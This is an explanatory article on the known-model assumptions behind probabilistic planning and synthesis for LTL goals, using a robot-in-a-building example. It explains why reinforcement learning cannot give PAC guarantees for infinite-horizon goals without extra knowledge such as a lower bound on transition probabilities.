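# Known-model assumptions of planning and synthesis that fail in reinforcement learning

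## What planning and synthesis take as known

Planning under uncertainty means computing a policy, a rule for choosing actions, for an agent whose actions have partly random results. When the goal is a formula of temporal logic, a language for requirements on how a run unfolds over time, a planner can return a policy with the probability that a run under it meets the goal, and can prove that no other policy does better. Reactive synthesis is a related problem in which the environment is an opponent rather than random, and the controller must meet its goal whatever the opponent does.

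The guarantees that planners and synthesis tools give depend on four things. The tools have a transition model, which gives the possible results of each action and their probabilities. They also have a finite list of symbolic states and an exact record of which facts named in the goal are true in each state. Finally, they can search the whole problem to the end. A reinforcement learning agent learns a policy by acting and observing what happens, and it usually starts without most of these. The example of a robot in a building with five places shows what each one does.

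### The robot and its goal

The robot starts in a loading bay. It must visit the depot repeatedly and never enter the stairwell, which it cannot climb out of. The only way from the bay to the depot crosses a landing beside the stairwell and then a hall.

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| bay | *go* | landing 1 |
| bay | *wait* | bay 1 |
| landing | *slow* | bay 0.5, hall 0.4, stairwell 0.1 |
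| landing | *fast* | hall 0.7, stairwell 0.3 |
| hall | *deliver* | depot 0.9, hall 0.1 |
| hall | *return* | landing 1 |
| depot | *leave* | hall 1 |
| stairwell | *stay* | stairwell 1 |

Planning and synthesis take as known a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over next states. A policy picks an action at each step, and may use the whole history of the run and randomise. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2011), a tutorial that covers the whole method below, uses the term "adversary" for a policy, and other authors use "strategy" or "scheduler". Once a policy is fixed, only chance determines the outcome, so every temporal-logic goal has a definite probability of being met, called the policy's satisfaction probability.

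Goals are stated in terms of propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about the current state. The robot needs two, "at the depot" and "in the stairwell". The labelling function maps each state to the set of propositions true there. It maps the depot to the set containing only the first, the stairwell to the set containing only the second, and the other three states to the empty set.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds goals from propositions with a few operators. "Next p" holds at a step if p holds at the following one. "p until q" holds if q comes true at some point and p holds at every step before that. The other two operators follow from these: "eventually p" means that p holds now or at some later step, and "always p" means that "not p" never comes true. The robot's goal is

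always eventually depot, and always not stairwell.

"Always eventually" means infinitely often, because at every point of the run another visit still lies ahead. No finite part of a run can show that the robot has met this goal, but a single step into the stairwell shows that it has failed. In contrast, whether a finitary formula such as "reach the depot within ten steps" holds is known after a fixed number of steps.

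### From the goal to a product

The goal concerns infinite runs, so the planner first translates the formula into an automaton, which has finite memory and reads the labels one at a time. Three states suffice here. The automaton goes to "visited" when it reads the depot label and to "waiting" when it reads the empty label. When it reads the stairwell label, it goes to "failed" and stays there. It accepts a run that passes through "visited" infinitely often and through "failed" only finitely often.

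A Rabin automaton accepts a run that visits one set of states infinitely often and another only finitely often. Forejt and colleagues use deterministic Rabin automata because a simpler type, the deterministic Büchi automaton, cannot express goals such as "eventually always p". In a deterministic automaton, each sequence of labels gives exactly one path, so the automaton adds bookkeeping without adding choices or changing any probability.

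In the worst case, the translation produces an automaton doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995), in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, showed that every method takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, because deciding whether every policy in an MDP meets an LTL formula with probability 1 is complete for double exponential time. They add that specifications tend to be short and programs large, and the running time is only polynomial in the size of the program.

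Next the planner runs the environment and the automaton side by side. Each state of the resulting product MDP pairs the robot's location with its progress toward the goal. Five places and three automaton states make fifteen pairs, but the robot can reach only five of them from the start, such as (hall, waiting) and (depot, visited). For this goal, the product therefore has no more reachable states than the building has places. If the goal were "visit the depot at least twice", the hall would appear three times, once each for zero visits so far, one visit, and two or more. A policy that depends only on the current product state is equivalent to a policy in the building that uses the automaton state as memory.

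### End components

An end component is a set of states and actions in which the agent can stay forever. The definition has two parts. None of the chosen actions may have any possible result outside the set, and the agent must be able to get from each state in the set to every other. The robot's product has three:

- the bay with *wait*
- the hall and the depot with *deliver* and *leave*
- the stairwell with *stay*

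The landing belongs to none, since both of its actions can end in the stairwell.

Under any policy, an infinite run in a finite MDP settles with probability 1 into some end component, where it visits the same states over and over. The planner can therefore check whether settling in each end component satisfies the task. The component made up of the hall and depot qualifies because it contains "visited" and does not contain "failed". A delivery attempt fails with probability 0.1, so the probability of k failures in a row is 0.1 to the power k. This approaches 0 as k grows, so the robot reaches the depot again with probability 1. The bay and the stairwell do not qualify. The bay is safe, but a robot that waits there never delivers anything.

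Forejt and colleagues state that the highest probability of satisfying the LTL goal equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component of the product. This result is useful because it turns a goal about infinite runs into a reachability goal, which requires eventually entering a target set of states. For the robot, the question is now how likely it is to get from the bay to the hall.

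### What the graph settles and what the numbers settle

The remaining work has two steps that require different knowledge. The planner first finds the states from which some policy wins with probability 1, then computes the highest probability of reaching those states. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) describes both steps, crediting Courcoubetis and Yannakakis.

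The first step needs only the graph, meaning which transitions are possible. The planner starts with a list of all states. In each pass it keeps a state only if the robot has a route from there to the target on which no action can lead off the current list. The first pass drops the stairwell, which has no way out. The second pass drops the landing, because *slow* and *fast* can both end in the stairwell, and the bay, because its only way forward is the landing. A third pass changes nothing, so the hall and the depot remain. The planner never checks whether a fall has probability 0.1 or 0.3. According to *Faster Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes with Low Treewidth* (2013), the first step reduces to two graph problems, finding the maximal end components and finding the states that can reach a target with probability 1. Both have efficient algorithms.

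The second step needs the numbers. Write B for the best probability of reaching the hall from the bay, and L for the same from the landing. They satisfy

B = max(B, L)

L = max(0.5 B + 0.4, 0.7)

where the two terms in the first line stand for *wait* and *go*, and those in the second for *slow* and *fast*. Value iteration solves such equations by starting from zero and applying the right-hand sides over and over. After n rounds the values are the best probabilities of reaching the hall within n steps.

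| Round | Bay | Landing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.775 |
| limit | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With one step to go, *fast* is better, at 0.7 against 0.4 for *slow*. From the third round on, *slow* is better, because rolling back to the bay only causes delay and the goal has no deadline. The best policy is to go, creep across the landing as many times as needed, and then shuttle between the hall and the depot. It satisfies the goal with probability 0.8.

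Forejt and colleagues warn that, even with a perfect model, a small change between rounds does not mean that the answer is close. In round 5 the largest change is 0.025, but the value for the bay is still 0.05 too low.

The *wait* action also gives the equations a false solution, B = 1, L = 0.9, in which the bay's high value is supported only by itself. Iterating up from zero avoids this solution, but iterating down from 1 gets stuck there. Palasamudram and colleagues find the same problem in a learner that keeps upper and lower bounds on each value, and they solve it by collapsing each end component into a single state. Choosing a policy from the values needs similar care, because at the limit *wait* and *go* both have value 0.8, and a robot that breaks the tie by always choosing *wait* never leaves the bay.

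*Qualitative Logics and Equivalences for Probabilistic Systems* (2009) argues that yes-or-no answers about whether a property holds with probability 0 or 1 are more robust to modelling errors than numerical answers. This is right for errors in the size of a listed probability. If the risk of a fall under *slow* is cut from 0.1 to 0.001 and the difference is added to the probability of moving to the hall, the best satisfaction probability rises from 0.8 to 0.998, but the hall and the depot remain the only states that win with probability 1.

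The first step may not depend on the exact transition probabilities, but it does depend on which of them are zero. Suppose that *deliver* sends the robot down the stairs once in a million attempts and that the model leaves this out. A robot that has to reach the depot infinitely often must attempt infinitely many deliveries, so it falls with probability 1. Once the fall is included, the hall and the depot no longer form an end component, and the best satisfaction probability in the whole building drops from 0.8 to 0. The smallest non-zero transition probability in an MDP, written p_min, measures how unlikely such a transition can be. It is 0.1 in the original table and one millionth in the altered one.

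### An opponent in place of chance

Reactive synthesis, in its stricter sense, means computing a controller that meets its goal against every permitted behaviour of the environment. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for MDPs too. In the strict version of the robot example, an opponent chooses the result of each action from those in the table. The 0.9 beside *deliver* no longer helps, since the opponent can keep the robot in the hall forever, and the robot cannot force the full goal from any state. It can still force the safety half, "always not stairwell", from some states. To find them, the solver starts from the stairwell and repeatedly adds every state in which each action lets the opponent push the robot into the set so far. This adds only the landing, because the robot can wait in the bay or keep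 to the hall and the depot. The bay, hall and depot are therefore the winning region, the states from which the controller can force the goal, which here is the safety half. This computation requires every move open to the opponent but no probabilities.

### Where the four inputs entered

Finding the end components and the probability-1 states used the graph of the transition model. Computing the figure of 0.8 and choosing *slow* over *fast* also used the transition probabilities.

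A finite state space lets the planner store one value per state and check every state in each pass, even when the space is large. In benchmarks that Forejt and colleagues report, value iteration solved a model with 1.87 million states in 16.6 seconds. A model with only 166,016 states took 368.8 seconds, because the values needed 70,681 rounds to converge instead of 345. Camera images and joint angles do not come as entries in a list of states, so the planner cannot apply the passes over the graph or the table of values to them unchanged.

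The automaton receives information about the building only through labels, so the planner's guarantee depends on those labels being exactly true. Suppose the labelling function wrongly marks the bay as the depot. Waiting in the bay then becomes an accepting end component, and the planner reports a satisfaction probability of 1 for a robot that never moves. This guarantee is worthless even though every later step of the computation is correct.

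Finishing the search matters most in the graph step. If the planner had stopped after its first pass, it would have wrongly listed the bay and the landing among the states that win with probability 1. Stopping value iteration early is less harmful if it starts from zero, because it can only underestimate the true probability of winning.

### What a learner has instead

A learner has samples. Alur and colleagues describe the standard setting as a simulator with two functions. One takes an action, draws the next state from the true distribution and returns it. The other resets the system to its initial state. The simulator may be the real machine, such as a robot that someone has to carry back to its starting position for each reset. Some work does not use resets.

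Under this convention, the learner still knows the finite sets of states and actions, and the simulator supplies the labelling function. Only the transition probabilities are unknown. A theorem proved in this setting therefore removes one of the planner's four inputs but still assumes two of the others, and those assumptions are worth checking when someone cites the theorem for a robot with cameras.

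Much of the planner's construction still works in reinforcement learning. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) describes the usual approach, in which the learner turns the formula into an automaton, forms the product with the environment and attaches rewards meant to steer it towards the goal. The learner can track its position in the product during a run without knowing any of the probabilities, but it cannot identify the end components from its runs. A thousand deliveries without a fall would be consistent with a safe hall, but a hall with a one-in-a-million chance of a fall on each delivery would produce the same record about 99.9 per cent of the time.

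Two kinds of guarantee are common for learners. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee means that the policy is near-optimal with high probability after a number of samples that can be computed in advance. In the formal version of Alur and colleagues, the learner outputs a policy at every step, and the user picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability p. A function h then gives a bound N such that, with probability at least 1 − p, at most N of all the policies the learner outputs fall short of the best by more than ε. For the robot and ε = 0.05, a policy must satisfy the goal with probability at least 0.75, so *slow* passes and *fast*, at 0.7, does not. The function h takes the numbers of states and actions, the size of the specification, 1/p and 1/ε, but not the transition probabilities, so the same N must hold for the building with the hidden fall and the building without it.

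Under an asymptotic guarantee, the learned policies become optimal in the limit. That is, with probability 1, the satisfaction probability of the nth policy converges to the best possible value as n grows. The guarantee sets no bound on how long this takes, so a learner that meets it may still recommend *wait* for its first billion steps. This makes it much less useful than a PAC guarantee to someone who has to decide on a given day whether to let the robot out, though it does rule out a learner that stays wrong forever.

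When one of the four inputs is missing, the guarantee that relied on it is lost if no guarantee remains, conditional if one remains given extra knowledge (for instance, a lower bound on p_min from the robot's manufacturer), and more demanding if one remains but requires more samples or computation. The outcome also depends on the kind of guarantee. Palasamudram and colleagues note that PAC learning is impossible without any knowledge of the transition probabilities, even for reachability goals, but their own algorithm still has an asymptotic guarantee.

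## Why no finite amount of experience replaces a known transition model

A learner can estimate transition probabilities by trying each action many times, but for goals with an infinite horizon, these estimates never give a PAC guarantee. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL goal is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some number H, the first H labels of any run determine whether it meets the goal. "Reach the depot within ten steps" is therefore learnable, but "eventually reach the depot", "never enter the stairwell" and the robot's full goal are not.

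Their PAC guarantee differs slightly from the one in the previous section. The learner draws N sample transitions and returns a single policy. In every environment and for every labelling of its states, that policy must be within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. As before, N may not depend on the transition probabilities. From here on, δ is the failure probability and p is a transition probability.

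### Two buildings that look the same

The proof starts from a pair of three-state MDPs, which can be described as a robot problem. The robot stands in a bay with a sticking door, which it can push on the left or the right. Most pushes do nothing, but occasionally the door gives way and the robot ends up permanently in either the hall or the stairwell. Its goal is "eventually hall".

| | Push *left* | Push *right* |
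|---|---|---|
| Building A | hall p, bay 1 − p | stairwell p, bay 1 − p |
| Building B | stairwell p, bay 1 − p | hall p, bay 1 − p |

The best policy is to push left every time in building A and right every time in building B. In its own building, each policy reaches the hall with probability 1, however small p is, because the goal has no deadline.

Suppose the door has not moved in any of the learner's samples. This record is equally likely in both buildings, so it contains no information about which one the robot is in. The learner therefore has to choose its policy the same way in both.

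If ε is below one half, no policy has a satisfaction probability of at least 1 − ε in both buildings. Under any policy, the door eventually gives way with probability 1, and the side of the last push decides where the robot lands. A last push on the left wins in A and loses in B, and a last push on the right does the opposite, so the policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two buildings add up to exactly 1.

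It follows that, after a record in which the door never moved, the learner has at most an even chance of returning a good policy in at least one of the buildings. It could do as well by tossing a coin. The probability of such a record is at least (1 − p)^N, so in that building the learner fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N. A PAC learner must keep this at or below δ, which gives

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

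For δ = 0.05 the bound takes these values:

| p | Samples needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 230 |
| 0.001 | about 2,300 |
| one in a million | about 2.3 million |

A fast simulator could generate any one of these numbers of samples, but the learner has to commit to N without knowing p. Suppose N is set to a million for δ = 0.05. If p is one in a million, the door stays shut through all the samples with probability 0.37, so the learner fails in one of the buildings with probability at least 0.18, which is above δ. Raising N to a billion doesn't help, because a smaller p produces the same failure. Yang and colleagues require N to be polynomial in its arguments, but the result holds without that requirement, since the lower bound on N goes to infinity as p goes to 0 and so exceeds every fixed number.

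A better simulator does not help either, because the theorem covers learners that can query any action in any state without first reaching that state. The bound already assumes that the learner spends all N samples on the door.

Letting the learner push until the door opens works if A and B are the only possibilities, and it takes 1/p pushes on average. But if there might be a third building where the door is welded shut, a learner there would push forever. If the learner instead gives up after some number of pushes, then for small enough p it will almost always give up in A and B too, before the door opens.

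### From one goal to every infinite-horizon goal

So far the argument covers only the goal "eventually hall". Yang and colleagues extend it to every non-finitary goal using uncommittable words. A word here is the infinite sequence of labels that a run produces.

Suppose the goal accepts a word made of some opening labels followed by a block that repeats forever. The word is uncommittable if some continuation makes the goal reject the run, however many times the block has already repeated. For example, a robot that shuttles between the hall and the depot forever meets its goal, but a fall after any number of rounds spoils the run. A rejecting word of the same form is uncommittable if success remains possible after any number of repetitions. A robot that waits in the bay forever fails to "eventually reach the depot", but it could still set off after any finite wait.

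Every non-finitary goal has an uncommittable word of at least one of these types. The proof uses two standard classes of goals, guarantee and safety. If a run meets a guarantee goal or violates a safety goal, some finite part of the run already shows this. The finitary goals are exactly those in both classes, so a non-finitary goal must fall outside at least one.

If a goal is not a guarantee goal, its Rabin automaton has a reachable accepting cycle with a path to a rejecting cycle. Otherwise, every run that entered an accepting cycle would be guaranteed to succeed. Some finite part of every successful run would then prove its success, which would make the goal a guarantee goal. The labels along the route through both cycles form an uncommittable accepting word. For a goal that is not a safety goal, the same argument with "accepting" and "rejecting" swapped gives an uncommittable rejecting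 word.

The last step builds the word into both buildings. The bay becomes a corridor whose places carry the opening labels and then the repeating block. One exit leads to a loop that repeats the block forever, and the other leads to places that carry the continuation. The run meets the goal exactly when the robot leaves by the correct exit, so the learner faces the sticking-door problem again, with the same lower bound on N. This construction works for any non-finitary formula, so choosing a different infinite-horizon goal does not avoid the theorem.

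### Why a deadline helps

The same door causes no difficulty when the goal has a deadline. If the goal is to reach the hall within ten steps and p is 0.001, even the best policy succeeds with a probability of only about 0.01. With ε = 0.05, every policy is then near-optimal, including one that pushes on the wrong side, so the learner does not need to know which building it is in. In general, a transition with probability p per step has at most about an H × p chance of occurring within H steps. If this chance is much smaller than ε, the learner can ignore the transition. Otherwise, the transition will show up in a reasonable number of samples.

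For the formal proof, Yang and colleagues turn a finitary formula into an automaton, form the product and pay a reward of 1 when the automaton first accepts. The expected total reward over H steps then equals the satisfaction probability. An existing algorithm called ORLC, which Dann and colleagues published in 2019, learns such finite-horizon problems with a PAC guarantee. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples it needs is at most

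(S·A·H³/ε² + S²·A·H⁴/ε) · log(1/δ),

where S is the number of product states and A the number of actions. There is no p in this expression. For finitary goals, then, losing the transition model only adds cost, though the cost can be large. In the worst case the doubly exponential automaton makes S enormous, and doubling the deadline multiplies the second term by 16.

### A second theorem, for safety goals

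At about the same time, Alur and colleagues proved that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety goals. They used the definition from the previous section, in which the learner outputs a policy at every step and may output at most N bad ones in total. Such a learner never has to stop sampling, so the proof must end differently.

In a robot version of the example, the goal is "always not stairwell", and the robot can stay in the bay or move to the hall for good. The hall floor is weak in one building and the bay floor is weak in the other, and a weak floor drops the robot into the stairwell with probability p per step. The best policy is to stay in the bay in the first building and to leave at once in the second. Each policy is safe with probability 1 in the building it suits, but again no single policy comes within ε of the best in both buildings when ε is below one half.

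Now suppose there is a PAC algorithm that, with probability at least 0.9, outputs at most N bad policies. We can choose p so small that, with probability at least 0.9, neither floor gives way while the learner produces its first 2N + 1 outputs. In each building, the probability is then at least 0.8 that neither floor gives way during this time and at most N of these outputs are bad.

As long as nothing happens, the learner behaves exactly as it would in a third building with two sound floors. In that building, the probability that at most N outputs are bad for a weak hall must therefore be at least 0.8, and so must the probability that at most N are bad for a weak bay. But every output is bad for at least one of the two, so the two events cannot both occur among 2N + 1 outputs. Mutually exclusive events cannot both have probability at least 0.8, so the algorithm does not exist.

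The theorems differ in scope. Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm handles every safety goal. A single unlearnable goal is enough to prove this, so the theorem leaves open whether other safety goals are learnable. Yang and colleagues give a counterexample for each non-finitary formula, which lets them identify exactly which formulas are learnable. Their result also covers learners that can query any state, and it applies to a larger class of safety goals, since Alur and colleagues consider only goals of the form "the run always stays within a permitted set". However, Alur and colleagues' proof directly covers learners that keep improving forever. They say that it can be modified for reachability goals, and Yang and colleagues say that their proof can be adapted to count bad policies.

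*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) traces the observation behind the two theorems to earlier work by Daca and colleagues, who noted in 2017 that statistical guarantees for a Markov chain require some information about the chain. It credits the theorems with formalising this observation. Palasamudram and colleagues still treat both theorems as settled in 2026.

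### Small errors over an infinite horizon

Both proofs rely on the fact that a tiny error in the model can completely change the value of a policy. Suppose the robot stays in the hall forever and the learner believes the floor is sound, but the floor gives way with probability one in a million per step.

| What the robot should achieve | Value if the floor is sound | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Stay safe for 1,000 steps | 1 | 0.999 |
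| Stay safe for 1 million steps | 1 | 0.37 |
| Stay safe for 10 million steps | 1 | 0.00005 |
| Stay safe forever | 1 | 0 |
| Discounted safe time, discount factor 0.99 | 1 | 0.9999 |

In the last row, the robot gets a reward for each safe step, multiplied by 0.99 for every step that has passed and scaled so that a robot that never falls gets 1 in total. The fall will probably come after hundreds of thousands of steps, when the remaining rewards add up to almost nothing, so it barely changes the total. Under "stay safe forever", a late fall counts as much as an early one.

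Alur and colleagues describe this difference in terms of robustness. A goal is robust if, for every MDP and every ε > 0, the best policy for a model with small enough errors in its transition probabilities is within ε of the best for the true MDP. Discounted rewards are robust, by a lemma of Kearns and Singh, but safety goals are not. Alur and colleagues give an MDP in which an arbitrarily small error makes a policy optimal for the wrong model when its true satisfaction probability is 0. Sampling shrinks the error in an estimate but never removes it, so it cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one, as the planner's graph step requires.

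### Which goals are learnable in general

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) turns this explanation into a general condition on objectives that assign a number to each infinite run. LTL goals are a special case, assigning 1 to runs that meet the goal and 0 to the rest. An objective is uniformly continuous if for every ε > 0 there is a horizon H such that any two runs that agree for the first H steps receive numbers within ε of each other. The paper proves that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable.

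The proof cuts each run off after H steps and scores it as if it continued in some fixed, arbitrary way. If H is large enough, this changes no score by more than ε/2, and ORLC applies to the resulting finite-horizon problem. The learner can find such an H whenever the objective is computable, meaning that a program can approximate the score of a run to any accuracy after reading finitely many steps. It increases H until the program no longer needs to read past step H.

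For LTL goals, uniform continuity gives the same boundary as before. An LTL goal scores every run either 0 or 1, so two scores that differ by less than 1 are equal. An LTL goal is therefore uniformly continuous when, for some fixed H, the first H steps of a run always determine whether the goal is true, which is the definition of finitary.

Several objectives that resemble LTL meet the condition. Yang and colleagues prove it for discounted reward machines, which are finite automata that give rewards for progress on a task. They also prove it for geometric LTL, in which operators such as "always" expire at random, and for a discounted reward scheme that approaches an LTL goal only in the limit of its parameters. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) gives a similar proof for a version of LTL that discounts delays. The required horizon for that version is log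 ε / log λ, where λ is the largest discount factor in the formula, or 299 steps for λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05.

These results show that some finite number of samples is enough, but that number may be far too large to be practical. In the general proof, each possible history of up to H steps becomes a separate state. The robot's original building has eight state-action pairs, so there could be up to 8^299 (about 10^270) histories of 299 steps. Yang and colleagues do not require the number of samples to be polynomial, because they ask only whether PAC learning is possible.

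The condition is also sufficient but not necessary. Yang and colleagues give the example of an objective that assigns 1 to every run except a single one with an endlessly changing pattern. This objective is not continuous, because a run can follow the forbidden pattern for any length of time before departing from it. But a memoryless policy produces that exact run with probability 0 in any finite MDP, so the learner can return such a policy without taking any samples. Yang and colleagues know of no objective in the literature that works like this.

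### What the experiments add

Yang and colleagues also checked whether existing algorithms need more samples as p shrinks. They tested 15 algorithms, combining five ways of turning an LTL goal into rewards with three standard learning methods (Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA). The main test used a single MDP of the sticking-door kind with the goal "eventually hall", five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001, and between 10 and 100,000 samples. For each setting they repeated the training many times and estimated how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best. They then recorded how many samples it took for 90 per cent of runs to come that close.

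For each p, the success rate rose along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples increased, and smaller values of p moved the curve to the right. The other algorithms gave similar results, as did a second test on a grid where moves often fail and some cells trap the agent. Someone who does not know p cannot tell which curve applies, and so cannot use the curves to determine how many samples to take.

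The paper reports that the number of samples needed "grows exponentially" as p decreases. This is misleading if it means exponential in 1/p. The lower bound grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, which is exponential only in the number of zeros after the decimal point in p. With a 90 per cent threshold (δ = 0.1), the bound is 16 samples at p = 0.1, 161 at 0.01 and 1,609 at 0.001.

A lower bound alone does not rule out that the number of samples the algorithms need grows faster than the bound. But the settings were chosen so that all the algorithms converged within 100,000 samples. If the number of samples needed had doubled every time 1/p rose by 10, it would have grown by a factor of 2^99 over the tested range. For the sticking door, a learner that just waits for the door to move comes close to the lower bound.

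The correction matters in practice because a transition ten times rarer needs only about ten times as many samples. If someone can give a lower limit for p in advance, the number of samples needed in this example is manageable. The theorem applies when no such limit is known. The experiment illustrates the dependence on p for 15 algorithms available in 2021, but it could not prove or refute a claim about all possible algorithms.

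### Are the counterexamples contrived?

Robotics tasks don't typically involve two actions that are indistinguishable until one of them ends in disaster. Alur and colleagues themselves note that learning from LTL goals has worked well in practice, even with continuous states, and suggest that realistic MDPs may have extra structure that makes learning possible.

If every relevant transition has a probability of at least 0.1, the lower bound is only 22 samples, so good empirical results are unsurprising and consistent with the theorem. The theorem implies that the learner cannot establish this minimum probability from its own data, so a guarantee must rely on knowledge from another source.

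The perfect symmetry of the two buildings also serves only to simplify the proof. The difficulty comes from a rare transition with permanent consequences, and real machines have many of those. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025), which studies goals that require visiting certain states repeatedly, finds that identifying the end components is a fundamental statistical difficulty that does not arise when the aim is a high average reward. The robot in the first example faced the same problem when it had to decide whether the hall and the depot formed a safe loop.

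Since no robot runs forever, a finitary goal is often enough, and Shao notes that many approaches use finite variants of LTL because infinite-horizon properties are hard to learn. But the deadline has to be part of the goal. Some of these variants judge finite runs without limiting their length, and Palasamudram and colleagues point out that goals in one of them, LTLf, translate into reachability goals. "Reach the depot before the episode ends" is therefore no easier than "eventually reach the depot" if nothing limits how long the episode lasts.

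A deadline can also change which policy is best. On the landing in the first example, *fast* is best only when time is short.

Finally, a guarantee that is strong for one period can be weak over many. Suppose a safe policy exists and the learner guarantees a policy within ε = 0.05 of it for a single shift. The robot may then fall in 5 per cent of shifts, and its probability of completing 100 independent shifts without a fall could be only 0.6 per cent. Raising this probability to 95 per cent would require an ε of about 0.0005 per shift, which would increase the 1/ε² term in the bound for ORLC by a factor of almost 10,000. The bound would still be finite and the operator could compute it in advance, but it depends on how long the robot will be in service, which the operator has to decide before training starts.

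## Extra knowledge that restores a guarantee, and its price

An operator who cannot build a deadline into the goal can still get a PAC guarantee by supplying a fact about the environment that samples cannot establish. The impossibility proofs rely on transitions that can be arbitrarily rare, so a useful fact must rule them out or ensure that they don't matter. Researchers have proposed several such facts, and each resulting guarantee holds only if the supplied fact is true.

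### A lower bound on every transition probability

The most direct candidate is a lower bound on p_min. According to *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs*, by Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, Brázdil and colleagues (2014) gave a PAC algorithm that uses p_min for reachability goals without a deadline, and described how to extend it to LTL. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) use p_min in an algorithm that the user can stop at any time. Palasamudram and colleagues build on that algorithm and give the details.

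The learner first uses p_min to decide whether a set of states and actions is an end component. Suppose that every result seen so far of the actions in the set, called staying actions, lies inside the set. If one of these actions had an exit, the exit would have probability at least p_min, so n tries would miss it with probability at most (1 − p_min)^n. The learner therefore accepts the set once it has tried every staying action n times, where

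n ≥ log(δ_C) / log(1 − p_min)

and δ_C is the allowed probability of missing an exit. With p_min = 0.05 and δ_C = 0.01, each staying action needs 90 tries.

Now suppose that 0.05 was wrong and one action has an exit with probability 0.005. All 90 tries miss it with probability 0.995^90, or about 0.64. In that case the learner certifies a set that the robot will eventually leave, and it cannot detect the mistake from the record, because 90 tries in a truly closed set would look the same. With the correct value of 0.005, the test would have required 919 tries.

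Guessing p_min too low is therefore much safer than guessing it too high. A guess that is ten times too low requires about ten times as many tries, but one that is too high can make the guarantee false without warning.

An exit could be missed at many places in a whole model, so Palasamudram and colleagues divide the allowed error among all the transitions that could exist, at most 1/p_min for each state-action pair. The robot's building has eight pairs, so for p_min = 0.05 and a total error of 0.01, the number of tries, n, rises from 90 to 189. The increase is modest because n grows only logarithmically as the allowed error shrinks.

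The learner then collapses each certified end component into a single state and puts bounds on the values. Suppose the robot has tried *fast* 100 times, reaching the hall 70 times and falling 30 times. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a margin of

c = √(ln(2/δ_P) / 2n),

or 0.163 for n = 100 and an allowed error δ_P of 0.01. The learner subtracts this margin from both observed frequencies, which leaves 0.537 for the hall, 0.137 for the stairwell and 0.326 unassigned. The lower bound on the value of *fast* treats the unassigned part as failure and the upper bound treats it as success, so the value lies between 0.537 and 0.863. After 10,000 tries with the same frequencies, the range is 0.684 to 0.716. The upper bound also depends on the end-component test. Until the learner has certified that the robot cannot leave the stairwell, the stairwell itself keeps an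 upper bound of 1.

The number of samples in the proof is far larger than this example suggests. Palasamudram and colleagues require each relevant action to be tried at least

32 · ln(2/δ_P) · r² / (ε² · p_min^(2r))

times, where r is the number of steps after which the best achievable probability of success is within ε/4 of its limit. For the robot, with ε = 0.05, r is 8 and the formula gives about 4 × 10^22 tries. The proof allows errors to multiply by 1/p_min at each step, which doesn't happen in a building like this one.

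Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, point out that a method for LTL by Voloshin and colleagues (2022) needs both p_min and a simulator that can start from any state. A real robot can seldom be placed in an arbitrary state, such as halfway through a fall.

If the environment is a program that draws random numbers, such as a model of a network protocol, someone may be able to read p_min from the code. For a physical robot, a manufacturer's failure rate helps, but the bound must cover every possible result of every action, including results nobody has thought of. A single rare transition, even a harmless one, lowers p_min for the whole model.

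### The graph and a settling time

Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, ask the user for an upper bound T on the best policy's "ε-state value mixing time". A policy's mixing time is the smallest t for which, from every starting state, the probability of reaching an accepting end component within t steps is within ε of the probability of ever reaching one.

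The learner keeps a list of known states, whose transition probabilities it has estimated accurately enough. It merges all other states into one, where it treats the goal as already met, and computes the policy with the best chance of success within T steps. This rewards reaching unknown states. If the policy is not yet near-optimal, it has at least a fixed probability of reaching an unknown state within T steps, so the learner keeps exploring. It recomputes the policy only when another state becomes known. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy is within 3ε of the best, after a number of steps that is polynomial in T, 1/ε, 1/δ and the sizes of the MDP and the automaton.

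In an example with eight states, T = 15 and a final tolerance of 0.01, all states became known after 274,968 steps, although the policy was optimal by step 204,468. With a tolerance of 0.05, the learner needed only 55,321 steps but chose one wrong action, which lowered the satisfaction probability from one state from 0.22445 to 0.22. The algorithm sometimes restarts from a random state when it appears to be stuck, so it must be able to reset to states other than the initial one.

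Later papers disagree about what this algorithm assumes. Yang and colleagues say it assumes knowledge of the time until the MDP reaches a steady state. Perez and colleagues say it requires the graph, and Majumdar and colleagues describe it as a method for finite-horizon goals. In the original paper, the goals are general LTL formulas, and the algorithm takes T, but not the graph, as input. However, the proof includes the claim that the learner must have identified the graph once all states are known, which doesn't follow because any finite number of visits can miss a sufficiently rare transition.

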